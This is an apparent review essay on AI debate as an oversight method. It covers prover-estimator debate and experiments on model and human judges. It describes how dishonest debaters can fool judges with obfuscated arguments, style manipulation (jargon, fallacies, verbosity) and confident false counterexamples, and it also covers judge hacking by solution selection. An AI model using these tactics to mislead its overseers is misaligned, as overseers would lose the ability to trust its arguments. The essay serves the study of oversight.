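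### When a few checks do worse than none

In the 100-step example, a judge who can't check everything does slightly better by checking a little than by checking nothing, because the checks are always accurate and every step matters to the conclusion. A 2026 experiment with fictional worlds tested limited checking where neither condition held.

The experimenter had a language model write page-long descriptions of three invented continents and 106 questions about them. Each question required combining several facts and had a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the description and argued for opposite answers, making three statements each. The judge, which was either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, did not see the description. It could ask an oracle, another copy of the 70B model, a limited number of yes/no questions about whether the description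 supported a particular assertion. The oracle could also reply that the description did not address the matter. The experiment involved no debate training.

The table gives the share of debates that the dishonest debater won.

| Judge | No questions | 1 question | 2 questions | 5 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | – |

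The larger judge was wrong more than four times as often with one question to the oracle as with none. The experimenter read the debates in which asking questions had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In about 60% of the larger judge's cases, the judge had asked about a true or roughly true statement by the honest debater, and the oracle had answered no. One judge asked whether the text stated that a body called the Directorate had paid a penalty in iron "without dispute". The text reported the payment and didn't mention any dispute, but the oracle answered no.

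The smaller judge usually made a different error. In about 80% of its cases, it asked whether an irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater was true, received a yes, and concluded that this debater had the better argument.

In both situations the judge gave one answer too much weight. Without questions it had to weigh all six statements against each other, but asking a question gave it one apparently solid fact, which might be wrong or have little to do with the dispute. A mistaken denial looks just like a valid refutation to the judge. A judge who strictly followed the rule that one exposed falsehood loses the debate would be especially easy to mislead this way.

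Each figure in the table comes from 318 debates, except the one for 20 questions, which comes from 39. The larger judge's increase from 6 wrong verdicts to 28 is too big to plausibly be chance, but the smaller judge's increase with one question could be. The perfect score with 20 questions is weak evidence that more checking solves the problem, since a judge that errs 5.3% of the time would get all 39 debates right about 12% of the time. The experimenter thought the mistaken denials might reflect a badly designed oracle more than a weakness of debate. The larger judge was right 98% of the time without checks, so these debates were far easier to judge than an obfuscated argument.

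### Prover-estimator debate

The main theoretical reply to obfuscated arguments changes who has to find the error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol in which a prover takes the proposer's role and an estimator replaces the critic. The prover gives an answer and splits it into subclaims, and the estimator assigns each subclaim a probability. The prover then picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right. The debate continues with that subclaim, which the prover splits in turn, until it reaches a claim that the judge can decide directly.

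In each round, the estimator's probabilities for the new subclaims imply a probability for the claim they support. If this differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover named, the prover earns a reward proportional to the difference, and it loses the same amount if it named the wrong direction. In the last round, the judge's ruling replaces the implied probability. The prover also receives a small reward at the start, which is larger on average when the estimator assigns a higher probability to the prover's answer. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

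Suppose each step of the flawed 100-step argument is a subclaim. The estimator rates the answer as certainly false, with exactly one wrong step, and gives each step a 99% chance of being correct. These estimates are consistent. The prover can't locate the error either, so the best it can do is pick a step at random and claim, for instance, that 99% is too low. In 99 cases out of 100 the step is correct and the prover gains 0.01. Otherwise it loses 0.99, so its average gain is zero.

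The rules reward the estimator simply for stating its uncertainty accurately, whereas an ordinary critic with the same knowledge would have to persuade the judge that an error exists somewhere. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) compare the situation to reviewing a program whose author has put all the logic into one giant function. The program is probably full of bugs, but the reviewer can't say where they are, and most likely the author can't either.

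Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any prover strategy, some estimator can keep the prover's average reward close to zero when the prover gives wrong answers. This estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover, as long as the prover splits each claim into a small number of subclaims. The computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims, so a real debate could not split an argument into 100 pieces at once.

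### The stability assumption

A dishonest estimator can abuse the right to be vague. Suppose the 100-step argument is sound, but the estimator says the answer is false and gives each step a 99% chance of being correct. The honest prover can pick any step and correctly say that 99% is too low, but this gains only 0.01, so the estimator is barely penalized for denying a true answer.

The estimator couldn't spread its doubt so thinly with every argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most published studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the favorable ones. Even if the estimator spreads its doubt evenly, it has to give each favorable study a 25% chance of being wrong. The prover can then gain 0.25 by picking any of them.

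The protocol therefore needs the prover's arguments to be stable. Suppose each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most $\varepsilon$, in any pattern. The argument is $\rho$-stable if

$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}]\le \rho\,\varepsilon .$$

$\rho$ is 4 for the drug studies and 100 for a chain of 100 necessary steps. The rewards grow by a factor of $\rho$ each round so that when the estimator contradicts itself or the judge, the honest prover gains more than it lost earlier. If the argument is $\rho$-stable and an honest prover can answer every subclaim correctly, the prover's average reward is at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the depth of the decomposition.

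The protocol rejects arguments that are not stable enough, even if they are sound. This is safe because a dishonest prover gains nothing by offering an unstable argument. But an honest prover may know the right answer and have no stable argument for it. Splitting the argument more gradually doesn't help. If the prover repeatedly halves the 100-step chain, each split has a $\rho$ of only 2, but reaching single steps takes seven splits. The number of debates needed for a clear training signal grows with $\rho^d$, which here is $2^7 = 128$.

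*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. If the critic shows that the proposer's argument is too sensitive to small errors, the proposer loses immediately. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the argument's structure, and the debate continues from there. If two-thirds of the studies supposedly support a false claim, the critic has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a study that the proposer has misrepresented, even without knowing which studies those are.

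Li and colleagues also prove a limit on any such protocol when the critic cannot locate the error and can only learn whether a step is correct by asking the judge. For the 100-step chain, their bound means the judge must be asked at least 80 questions to reach the right verdict 90% of the time, whether or not the argument is sound. A critic that knew which step was wrong would need to ask only one question.

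Barnes argued, in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, that prover-estimator debate doesn't solve her original examples. She had asked how to tell a long, honest argument from an obfuscated one, and the protocol rejects both. Its guarantee doesn't cover arguments in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. She also said the problem might be less common than she had feared, because her method for building obfuscated arguments may not work for every claim, and the honest debaters in her experiments could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving proved that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth, but nobody knows how often real questions have such evidence.

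The theory also treats the judge's final ruling as correct, so it doesn't help a critic who knows that a step is wrong but can't convince the judge. It further assumes that the estimator has access to the same knowledge as the prover. Irving wrote in the comments that a much stronger prover could make arguments that the estimator can't defend against.

The main theorem needed repair because the original preprint defined stability incorrectly. Three newly added authors found the error and fixed it in a July 2026 revision. The proof still constructs the estimator with a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, which nobody would have in a real case. It shows that a good estimator exists, but not that debate training would produce one.

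### Training a prover and an estimator

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train both the prover and the estimator using QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Both roles started as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, and later runs used 3B and 8B versions. Larger commercial models served as the oracle, which decided the final subclaims by majority vote over several checks.

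The researchers updated the estimator in every iteration to reduce the squared error between its probabilities and the oracle's labels. This gave the estimator more direct help than it gets in the theoretical protocol, where it learns only from winning and losing. They updated the prover every fifth iteration, using GRPO with a KL penalty.

Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its squared error fluctuated throughout. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and its KL divergence from the starting model was almost flat, so it was behaving much as it had before training. The 3B and 8B runs were similarly noisy. In a sample debate from the 3B run, the prover's subclaims drifted from the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level even though it had access to the passage.

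Guan and Hou conclude that gradient-based training may not find honesty even when the rules make it the best strategy. This is true in general, and it matters for a protocol whose guarantee concerns the best possible estimator. But their experiment is weak evidence that it explains this failure. A run of 100 iterations updated the prover at most 20 times, and models that can't write coherent subclaims or estimate their truth would probably fail under any rules. They also report in their abstract that agents learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, which is hard to reconcile with a prover that barely changed.

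The experiment did not test obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou kept the debates shallow to save compute, and they built no examples with hidden errors. They propose training the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate, then resuming joint training. They would test the estimator on hidden errors only once joint training is stable.

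## How model judges treat critiques they could check

Experiments on code and logic puzzles show that some model judges often don't check critiques they could check by hand, and that a judge can also reward a counterexample whose arithmetic is wrong.

Elasky and colleagues measured how well weaker models judging debates by stronger ones could tell right answers from wrong ones. They tested five pairings of models, without any training. In each pairing, the stronger model played both proposer and critic, and the critic was free to agree with the proposer. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposer's answer. The code tasks were 976 programming-contest problems from CodeContests+, where a program counted as correct if it passed hidden tests. The logic tasks were 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few example grids with their transformed versions, and the solver must work out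 the rule and apply it to a new grid.

Judges were scored by macro-F1, which averages a judge's score on correct answers with its score on incorrect ones, so a judge can't do well by approving every answer. The table shows how many points (hundredths of macro-F1) the judge gained from debate compared with consultancy, where no critic replies. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own, such as tracing the code or deriving the puzzle's rule. Each range covers the full format and a shorter version without the later speeches.

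| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 61–67% | 25–53% |

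The first three gains are too large to be due to chance. In the last two pairings, the experiment could have missed a real gain of up to about 3 to 5 points.

Where debate helped, it mainly stopped the judge from approving wrong answers. These approvals were 7 to 10 percentage points less common than under consultancy, while the judge rejected right answers about as often under both. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first assessment. Further argument between the two sides changed at most 6% of verdicts in these three pairings and did not improve the scores.

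### Claims to verify and testimony to summarize

Elasky and colleagues explain the split between the pairings with two conditions. The critic must be better at classifying answers as right or wrong than the judge is from the answer alone. The judge must also verify the critique's claims rather than summarize them as testimony.

The larger Qwen pairing met the first condition easily. Its judge scored 0.661 when it saw only the program and 0.846 when it also saw the critic's first assessment. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge working alone, and the critic in the smaller Qwen pairing was only 0.7 points better, so neither could help its judge much. All five debater models were better at checking answers than at producing them, including the two whose critiques didn't help. Whether critiques helped depended instead on how much better the critic was than the judge. When the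 researchers replaced the Qwen judge with the same 122B model that was debating, the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The stronger judge scored much higher than the original judge without a critic (0.805, up from 0.692) and about the same with one.

The gpt-oss judge fails the second condition most clearly. It did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts when there was no critic, but in only 16–31% when there was one. In most of the remaining verdicts, it restated what a debater had said or showed no working.

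There is less evidence for the second condition than for the first. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so nobody has seen what happens when a judge believes a much better critic without checking. In this experiment, such a judge might have gained just as much. The judges in the three successful pairings scored within 3 points of their critics, which they could also have done by copying the critics' opinions. The gpt-oss judge's score hardly changed when it stopped checking (0.777 under consultancy, 0.787 in debate), presumably because its critic was about as accurate as the judge itself.

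The second condition matters more once training begins, because a judge that accepts objections without checking them rewards false ones as much as true ones. Critics made many false objections to code, usually because they traced the program incorrectly. In the smaller Qwen pairing, a third of the critic's objections were to correct programs.

### How many valid refutations did the judges ignore?

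The verification rates cover only correct verdicts, so they don't show how a judge behaves when it ignores a valid refutation and approves a wrong answer. A separate review of the gpt-oss judge's mistakes found some checking in 35% of those made under consultancy and none of those made in debate. That fits the same pattern, but in many of those debates the critic had made no valid objection for the judge to ignore.

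The published totals do limit how often the judge could have overruled the critic's correct objections. In the smaller Qwen pairing, the critic approved a wrong answer in 13.0% of debates and the judge did so in 14.9%, so in at least 1.9% of debates the judge approved a wrong answer that the critic had rejected. The critic correctly rejected answers in 21.9% of debates, which means the judge overruled at least 9% of those objections. The same calculation gives at least 8% for the larger Qwen pairing. For gpt-oss, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 89%, a range too wide to be much use.

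Even an exact count would only approximate the number of ignored refutations, because a critic can be right that an answer is wrong but give a bad reason. A critic can also find a good reason to reject an answer and still accept it. In one ARC puzzle, the critic noticed that the proposer's grid contained two copies of the input pattern, decided that this proved nothing, and agreed with the proposer. The judge used the dropped objection to correctly reject the grid, and marked the critic wrong for agreeing.

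The verification rates have other weaknesses. The reviewer, a Claude Opus model, filled in a questionnaire about each verdict, and no person checked a sample of its work. It rated another Claude Opus model's checking at close to 100%. Each rate rests on only 51 to 89 verdicts. A judge can also look careful without testing anything that matters. One program had to build a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to $s$. It accepted any $s$ of at least $n$, although the smallest possible total is $2n-1$. Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs and one trivial case, filled in a table of ticks and approved the program. The reviewer called this "verification theater". In the debate, the judge tried $n=3$ and $s=3$, saw that no such tree exists, and rejected the program. Elasky and colleagues credit the critic, who argued from the $2n-1$ lower bound. But the critic's initial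 assessment had included $n=2$ and $s=2$, which is also impossible, and had recorded the program's "Yes" as the right output.

### A counterexample the judge was right to reject

Elasky and colleagues illustrate the failures with a debate in which, they say, the gpt-oss judge ignored a correct counterexample. The problem asks for the smallest number of grid points to block so that no point within distance $n$ of the origin is connected to any point farther away. The proposer's program printed 4 times the smallest power of two that is at least $n$. The critic objected that the program fails for $n=0$, where the answer is 1. The judge approved the program on the grounds that it has a special case for zero.

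In the full transcript, the program has a special case that prints 1 when $n$ is 0. The critic misread the code as printing $4n$, and the judge checked the disputed input and correctly said the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues say the judge invented the special case, but it is missing only from their shortened listing of the program.

The program does fail on other inputs. For $n=4$ it prints 16, but the correct answer is 20. Points such as (3, 2) lie within distance 4, and the smallest ring that encloses all such points is the diamond $|x|+|y|=5$, which has 20 points. The critic could have given this as a valid refutation that the judge could check, but instead endorsed the proposer's formula as correct. The judge's own table of checks listed an expected output of 64 for $n=10$. The right answer is 56, so the judge had taken its expected value from the formula it was supposed to be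 testing.

Elasky and colleagues call this kind of mistake frame inheritance, in which the judge does check the answer, but against the proposer's version of the problem. They found it in 89–100% of the wrong ARC answers that judges approved. Because the judge is already checking, urging it to work harder may not help. A critic can help by giving the judge something to test that doesn't come from the proposer's account, such as an example grid that the proposer's rule gets wrong.

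### Instructions to the judge

The judges that skipped their checks had been instructed to make them. For code, the judge was supposed to trace at least one example, distrust the proposer's defense of its own program, and reject a program only if it could show a specific input that fails. These instructions sometimes led the judge to make up a failure. In one debate, both debaters correctly said that a program worked, but the Qwen judge overruled them, claiming that the program would overwrite the last item of a list. The line just above the one the judge quoted prevents that.

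The researchers tried a simpler prompt without these instructions. The Qwen judge's consultancy score rose from 0.692 to 0.774 and its debate score barely changed, so the gain from debate fell to 7.3 points. They consider this the more reliable estimate for that pairing. The gpt-oss judge did worse in every format under the simpler prompt, partly because it produced more verdicts that the software couldn't read. So instructions that improve one judge's checking may harm another's.

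The judge was instructed not to mark a program incorrect for "contrived corner cases or unrealistic inputs". But hidden tests often contain corner cases, and a program that fails one is incorrect by the experiment's own standard. The instruction could therefore have led the judge to dismiss correct counterexamples as contrived. Elasky and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

### Selecting critiques by how well they persuade

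Arcadia Alignment studied what happens when critics are under pressure to persuade, without training any model. For each question, the group had a debater write 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker judge read each solution with each of its critiques and answered "yes" or "no" when asked if the solution was correct. The score was the probability the judge assigned to "yes". In a longer version, the debater also wrote 20 rebuttals to each critique. The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B.

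The group then simulated a critic that writes $m$ critiques and keeps the one that lowers the score most. If a solution has $M$ critiques ranked from least to most damaging, this critic uses the one with rank $r$ with probability

$$\left(\frac{r}{M}\right)^m-\left(\frac{r-1}{M}\right)^m.$$

With $M=50$ and $m=10$, the selective critic uses the most damaging critique 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a random choice, and one of the top five 65% of the time. The average of the judge's scores, weighted by these probabilities, measures how well each solution survives this critic. The group then applied the same procedure to the solutions, this time favoring high averages, and measured how often the selected solution was correct. They call the method nested best-of-N because it uses the selection procedure on critiques and then again on solutions.

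On 10 contest problems from the LiveCodeBench collection, selecting solutions with no critic present raised the judge's scores but lowered the share of correct solutions, a clear case of judge hacking. Adding an unselected critique to each solution prevented this. Selecting the most damaging critiques made no clear further difference to accuracy, either on these problems or on the logic puzzles and formal proofs the group also tested.

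One possible explanation is that the method chooses between solutions only by how their scores rank, so harsher critiques change nothing if they lower the scores of right and wrong solutions alike. This was likely, because the critic's instructions forbade it to concede even when the solution was correct. Another possibility is that there was a small benefit but the experiment was too noisy to detect it, since heavy selection makes each estimate depend on a few critiques. A follow-up analysis posted with the results found that averaging over many critiques helped a lot, while favoring the damaging ones added little except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals.

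Results differed widely between questions, which the overall average does not show. On five of the ten LiveCodeBench problems, selecting damaging critiques improved accuracy, and the selected critiques were better at working out numerical counterexamples. Arcadia Alignment concluded that a numerical counterexample is the easiest way to convince the judge that a solution is wrong, though finding one was at the limit of the critic's ability.

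### The random-walk example

The group published two critiques of the same wrong program to show the difference. The problem comes from AtCoder, a Japanese programming-contest site. A tree has $N$ arms of length $M$ that meet at a central point. A walker starts at the center, moves to a random neighboring point at every step, and paints each point it reaches. The program has to give the expected number of steps until everything is painted. The proposer's program used the formula

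$$NM(NM+N-1),$$

which it had checked only against the sample case $N=2$, $M=2$, where it correctly gives 20.

The weaker critique was that no formula this simple could be right, because the true answer would involve a sum like $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots$. It gave $N=3$, $M=2$ as a case where the formula would almost certainly fail, but didn't include the correct value. It also included a calculation for $N=2$, $M=1$, but the result, 6, matches the formula. After reading this critique, the judge gave the proposer a 59% chance of being right.

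In the stronger critique, the critic claimed that the answer for $N=2$, $M=1$ is 4, while the formula gives 6, and that this one counterexample "definitively breaks the formula". The judge's estimate fell to zero.

The correct value is 5. With two arms of length 1, the walker's first step always paints one of the two end points. Let $E$ be the expected number of further steps. The walker must return to the center, which takes one step, and then has an even chance of moving to the unpainted end. If it goes to the painted end instead, it is back where it was. So

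$$E=2+\tfrac12E,$$

which gives $E=4$, and the total is $1+4=5$. The official solution agrees. It comes from evima, in *Random Walk on Tree*, and its general formula is

$$M^2\left(2N\left(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1N\right)-1\right).$$

This equals 5 for $N=2$, $M=1$ and 20 for the sample case, which is why the proposer's formula seemed to work.

The judge was therefore right to reject the program, and the input in the stronger critique does break the formula, but the calculation that persuaded the judge was wrong. The weaker critique made a different mistake with the same input. Its general argument was correct, since the true formula contains that sum, and the proposer's formula does fail in the case it named, giving 48 instead of 40 for $N=3$, $M=2$. The judge gave much less credit to this sound argument, which had no final number, than to a finished calculation with a wrong result.

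This judge had to answer in one word, so it had no room to work through the steps. The group also tried a judge that could reason in writing, and the overall LiveCodeBench results hardly changed, but they don't say how that judge scored these two critiques. A single pair of critiques, chosen as an illustration, can't show which difference between them changed the judge's estimate. A direct test would give the judge an equally confident false claim about a correct program. If its estimate fell just as far, the judge would be rewarding the appearance of a counterexample, and a critic in training could win by stating any plausible number.

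### Real flaws that follow false ones

Arcadia Alignment observed that judges distrust a real flaw when it comes after several false ones, but did not measure the effect. The random-walk critiques don't fit this observation neatly. In the stronger one, the critic also tried two cases where the formula turned out to be right, and admitted this, before reaching the counterexample, yet the judge still believed the critique.

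Another of the group's published critiques illustrates how the effect might arise. The task was to maximize a factory's capacity by buying two types of machine within a budget. To find the cheapest mix, the program repeatedly compared two options and discarded part of the range. This works only if the cost falls steadily to a single low point and then rises. The critic correctly pointed out that the cost can rise and fall several times. It then listed a second flaw, but conceded that the line of code was "correct in isolation". Finally, it worked through what it called a "concrete failing case" and found that the program gave the right answer.

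The program does fail on a case with numbers just as small. Suppose a large machine has capacity 10 and costs 20, a small one has capacity 1 and costs 3, and the budget is 63. The best possible capacity is 31, from three large machines and one small one, which uses the whole budget. To test whether 31 is affordable, the program first compares buying 10 small machines with buying 21, adding enough large ones in each case to reach 31. The totals are 90 and 83. Because 21 is cheaper, the program discards every option with fewer than 10 small machines, including the best one, and wrongly concludes that 31 is out of reach.

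The critic had found the real flaw but had no example of it. A judge that saw two objections fail would have some reason to doubt the remaining one, especially when the critic was told to attack every solution, right or wrong. That doubt is reasonable only if the judge can't check the objection. Arcadia Alignment don't give the judge's score for this critique, but this was the question where selecting more damaging critiques reduced accuracy.

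### Critics and judges from the same model family

In all five of Elasky and colleagues' pairings, the critic and the judge came from the same developer, usually from the same series of models. Related models may interpret each other's explanations more accurately, but they may also make the same mistakes. In the grid-point debate, the proposer, the critic and the judge all accepted the same wrong formula, although the critic and the judge may have taken it from the proposer's argument.

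There is good evidence that related models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap substantially more between models that share a developer or base architecture. The overlap is also greater between more accurate models, so it may not shrink as models improve.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had models review 30 pieces of code and documentation that contained 150 planted errors. When one model reviewed the same material in separate sessions, 52.2% of the errors that either review found appeared in both. When the reviewers came from different developers, the overlap was 37–46%. One review by the model that wrote the material and one by an outside model together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews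 by the strongest outside model, so the advantage may have come from using a better reviewer. Some of the records for the original model were also of uncertain quality.

These results concern finding errors, and a judge that would never have noticed an error may still recognize it when a critic points it out. When Elasky and colleagues used the same Qwen model as debater and judge, the critique still added 3.3 points under the original prompt, so critiques sometimes helped even an identical model. Under the simpler prompt the gain was 1.9 points, which could be chance. None of these studies showed the same valid refutations to equally capable judges from the critic's model family and from other families, which would be necessary to find out whether family affects the credit judges give.

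A judge from another family would probably still share many of the critic's mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another or best explains it, and the full panel did not do meaningfully better than its best member. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. By the standard formula, ten such judges carry as much information as about 3.5 independent ones ($10/(1+9\times0.21)$).

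Arcadia Alignment always used debaters and judges from different developers. A Claude model's miscalculated random-walk counterexample still completely persuaded a Qwen judge.

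## How human judges overlook sound counterarguments

The original debate proposal relied on human judges, who may favor the side with the more impressive style or already believe the answer that a critic is trying to refute. Experiments with people show both effects, but in some, debate also helped judges reach the truth.

### The same case against a different style

Liu and colleagues tested how much a judge's verdict depends on style by changing how one side of a debate argued and leaving the other side's text unchanged. They used four short detective stories with known solutions. For each story, one language model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each model gave an opening account of the facts, an argument and a rebuttal, and neither could invent evidence. The human judges read the debate but not the story.

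The researchers then had a model rewrite one side's argument and rebuttal to exploit one of four weaknesses in human judgment. Each story had one unaltered debate and 16 rewritten ones, for a total of 68 debates. Half of the rewritten debates favored the side that accused the culprit, and half favored the other side. Each of 369 people judged one debate, with a small bonus for choosing the right side.

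On average, the rewriting moved judgments 8.6 percentage points toward the rewritten side, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2.

| What the rewritten side did | Shift toward that side (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Kept returning to the facts in its opening (anchoring) | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Used fallacies, such as pretending that only two explanations exist | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Used technical or legal-sounding jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
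| Wrote at greater length and added a supporting reason (verbosity) | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first information one receives. Only 72 to 76 people judged each kind of manipulation, so no single kind had a statistically significant effect, and there was no evidence that one worked better than another.

The 8.6-point shift is an average over the two speaking positions. Judges chose the first speaker in 66.9% of debates when that side had the rewritten text and in 49.7% when the opponent had it, and the shift is half the difference. In unaltered debates, they chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time, so rewriting the first speaker's text did not raise that side's share, while rewriting the second speaker's text lowered it by 21 points. Only 72 people judged unaltered debates, so some of this imbalance may be due to chance.

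### What happened to the unchanged side

According to the published counts, judges chose the right side in about 51% of the unaltered debates and 52% of the rewritten ones, little better than chance. The rewriting didn't reduce overall accuracy because it helped the correct side as often as it hurt it. If the two cases were equally common, as the researchers planned, the debater accusing the real culprit won about 60% of debates when it had the rewritten text and 43% when its opponent did. In the second case, that debater used the same words as in the unaltered debate.

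A sound rebuttal can therefore earn less reward when the opponent changes its style, even if the rebuttal and the evidence stay the same. Training would also reward an honest debater for adopting that style. Liu and colleagues didn't test what happens when both sides use it.

The 8.6-point figure probably doesn't carry over to ordinary debates, because the rewritten debates that people saw had already swayed at least one language model. The researchers first tested the rewritten debates on six models, kept those that moved at least one model toward the rewritten side and none away from it, and regenerated the rest.

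The unchanged side also couldn't respond to the manipulation, because its rebuttal answered a fixed summary of the opponent's case rather than the opponent's actual words. In a real debate, that side could point out a fallacy or translate the jargon, which might remove some of the effect. But the researchers told the models which manipulations to use, and a model trained to win might discover more effective ones.

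The experiment doesn't measure how often judges reject valid refutations. The debater that accused the culprit had the right answer, but not all of its arguments were necessarily valid. Judges' accuracy was close to chance even without manipulation, so the evidence they saw may often have been inconclusive.

### The judges' written reasons

Some judges' explanations show more clearly how they treated particular evidence. In one story, the thief wears high heels that leave deep marks in the carpet, and the innocent suspect is a colonel with large pockets. One judge mentioned both clues but gave the decisive one, the marks, too little weight and chose the colonel, writing that his pockets "provided a better opportunity than the indentations in the carpet". The colonel's accuser had the longer, rewritten text.

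Among judges who explained their verdicts on the necklace theft, 29 of the 34 who relied mainly on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. Across all four stories, 77% of judges who relied mainly on physical evidence were right, compared with 46% of the others. Liu and colleagues suggest that directing judges toward certain types of evidence might help, but most of this difference comes from the necklace theft. In a story about a missing quarterback, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the others (12 of 19 right, against 31 of 41), and in the two hardest stories hardly anyone cited it. Relying on physical evidence also didn't protect judges from the manipulation, as those who did so chose the rewritten side in 31 of 45 debates.

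After the verdict, the researchers asked judges which side had seemed more biased in its style or reasoning. About 30% of the judges of rewritten debates correctly named the rewritten side. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges of these debates, but they were no more accurate (52% compared with 51%). Distrusting a manipulative style doesn't help when the manipulative side is right, as it was in about half of these debates. Some judges may also have called a side biased because they had already decided against it. Nearly half of those who read an unaltered debate reported bias too.

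Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. They attribute this difference to speaking order. But the culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the difference may have arisen only because the first two stories were easier.

### When the judge already believes the answer

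Confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes, could matter a great deal in the proposer-critic format. The judge usually reads the proposer's answer before any objection to it, and may already be convinced before reading a refutation.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied how people check answers from a model they expect to be right. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants knew that GPT-4 was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, then saw GPT-4's answer and explanation and updated their estimates. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI and gave a final estimate.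 Half of them also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up.

GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants' final accuracy was 74% without the suggestions and 73% with them, so they would have done about as well by accepting all of GPT-4's answers. When GPT-4 was wrong, their confidence in its answer rose after they read it and, on average, rose again after their research. It rose less than when GPT-4 was right, so the research helped them somewhat to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

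Many participants treated a failure to find contrary evidence as support for the model. One wrote that nothing they found "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". This reasoning is partly sound, as an invented example shows. Suppose a participant thinks an answer is 75% likely to be right, and research turns up a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones. Someone who finds no contradiction should raise their confidence to

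$$\frac{0.75\times0.98}{0.75\times0.98+0.25\times0.70}\approx 81\%,$$

even if the answer is in fact wrong. But someone who does find a contradiction should drop to about 17%. If ten people research wrong answers, seven of them should end at 81% and three at 17%, for an average of about 62%. Good reasoning lowers average confidence in wrong answers, even though most of the individuals become more confident.

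The participants' average confidence went up instead. They may have read too much into an unsuccessful search, or they may have found contradictions and dismissed them. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and only the second would resemble a judge ignoring a refutation. No critic showed participants what was wrong with an answer. They did get suggestions, but experts thought that only 39% of those for the wrong answers would lead a non-expert in the right direction. The result is also based on only the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong.

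### Hearing the other side

An earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues was closer to a debate. Each of 192 people answered four questions after chatting with a language model that was right 75% of the time on its own. People who only chatted with the model were right 69% of the time, compared with 73% for those who first read arguments it had written for both answers. *Confirmation bias* (2025), the extended version of the paper, adds that reading both arguments improved accuracy on questions the model got wrong, although it gave no overall advantage. A counterargument can therefore help people who would otherwise trust a mistaken model, at least when they read it before the conversation.

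Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed a 2022 experiment, led by Samuel Bowman, that had seemed to show people supervising a chatbot well. People working with the chatbot had answered difficult questions more accurately than people or the chatbot could alone, and they said they had cross-examined it. But on the factual questions, people sent fewer messages in conversations that ended in a right answer (4.5 on average) than in those that ended in a wrong one (5.6), and they did best when they sent none.

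The researchers suggest that people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the chatbot told them. This can raise accuracy without anyone noticing an error in the chatbot's reasoning, but it stops working once the person has no knowledge that the chatbot lacks. The pattern could also arise because harder questions lead to longer conversations. The pattern didn't appear in questions about long stories, where people had little knowledge of their own to use.

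Carro and colleagues provide the best recent evidence that debate can overcome a mistaken belief. They chose scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Judges chose between two specific claims, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When judges instead questioned a single model that argued for one of the claims, whether true or false, their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

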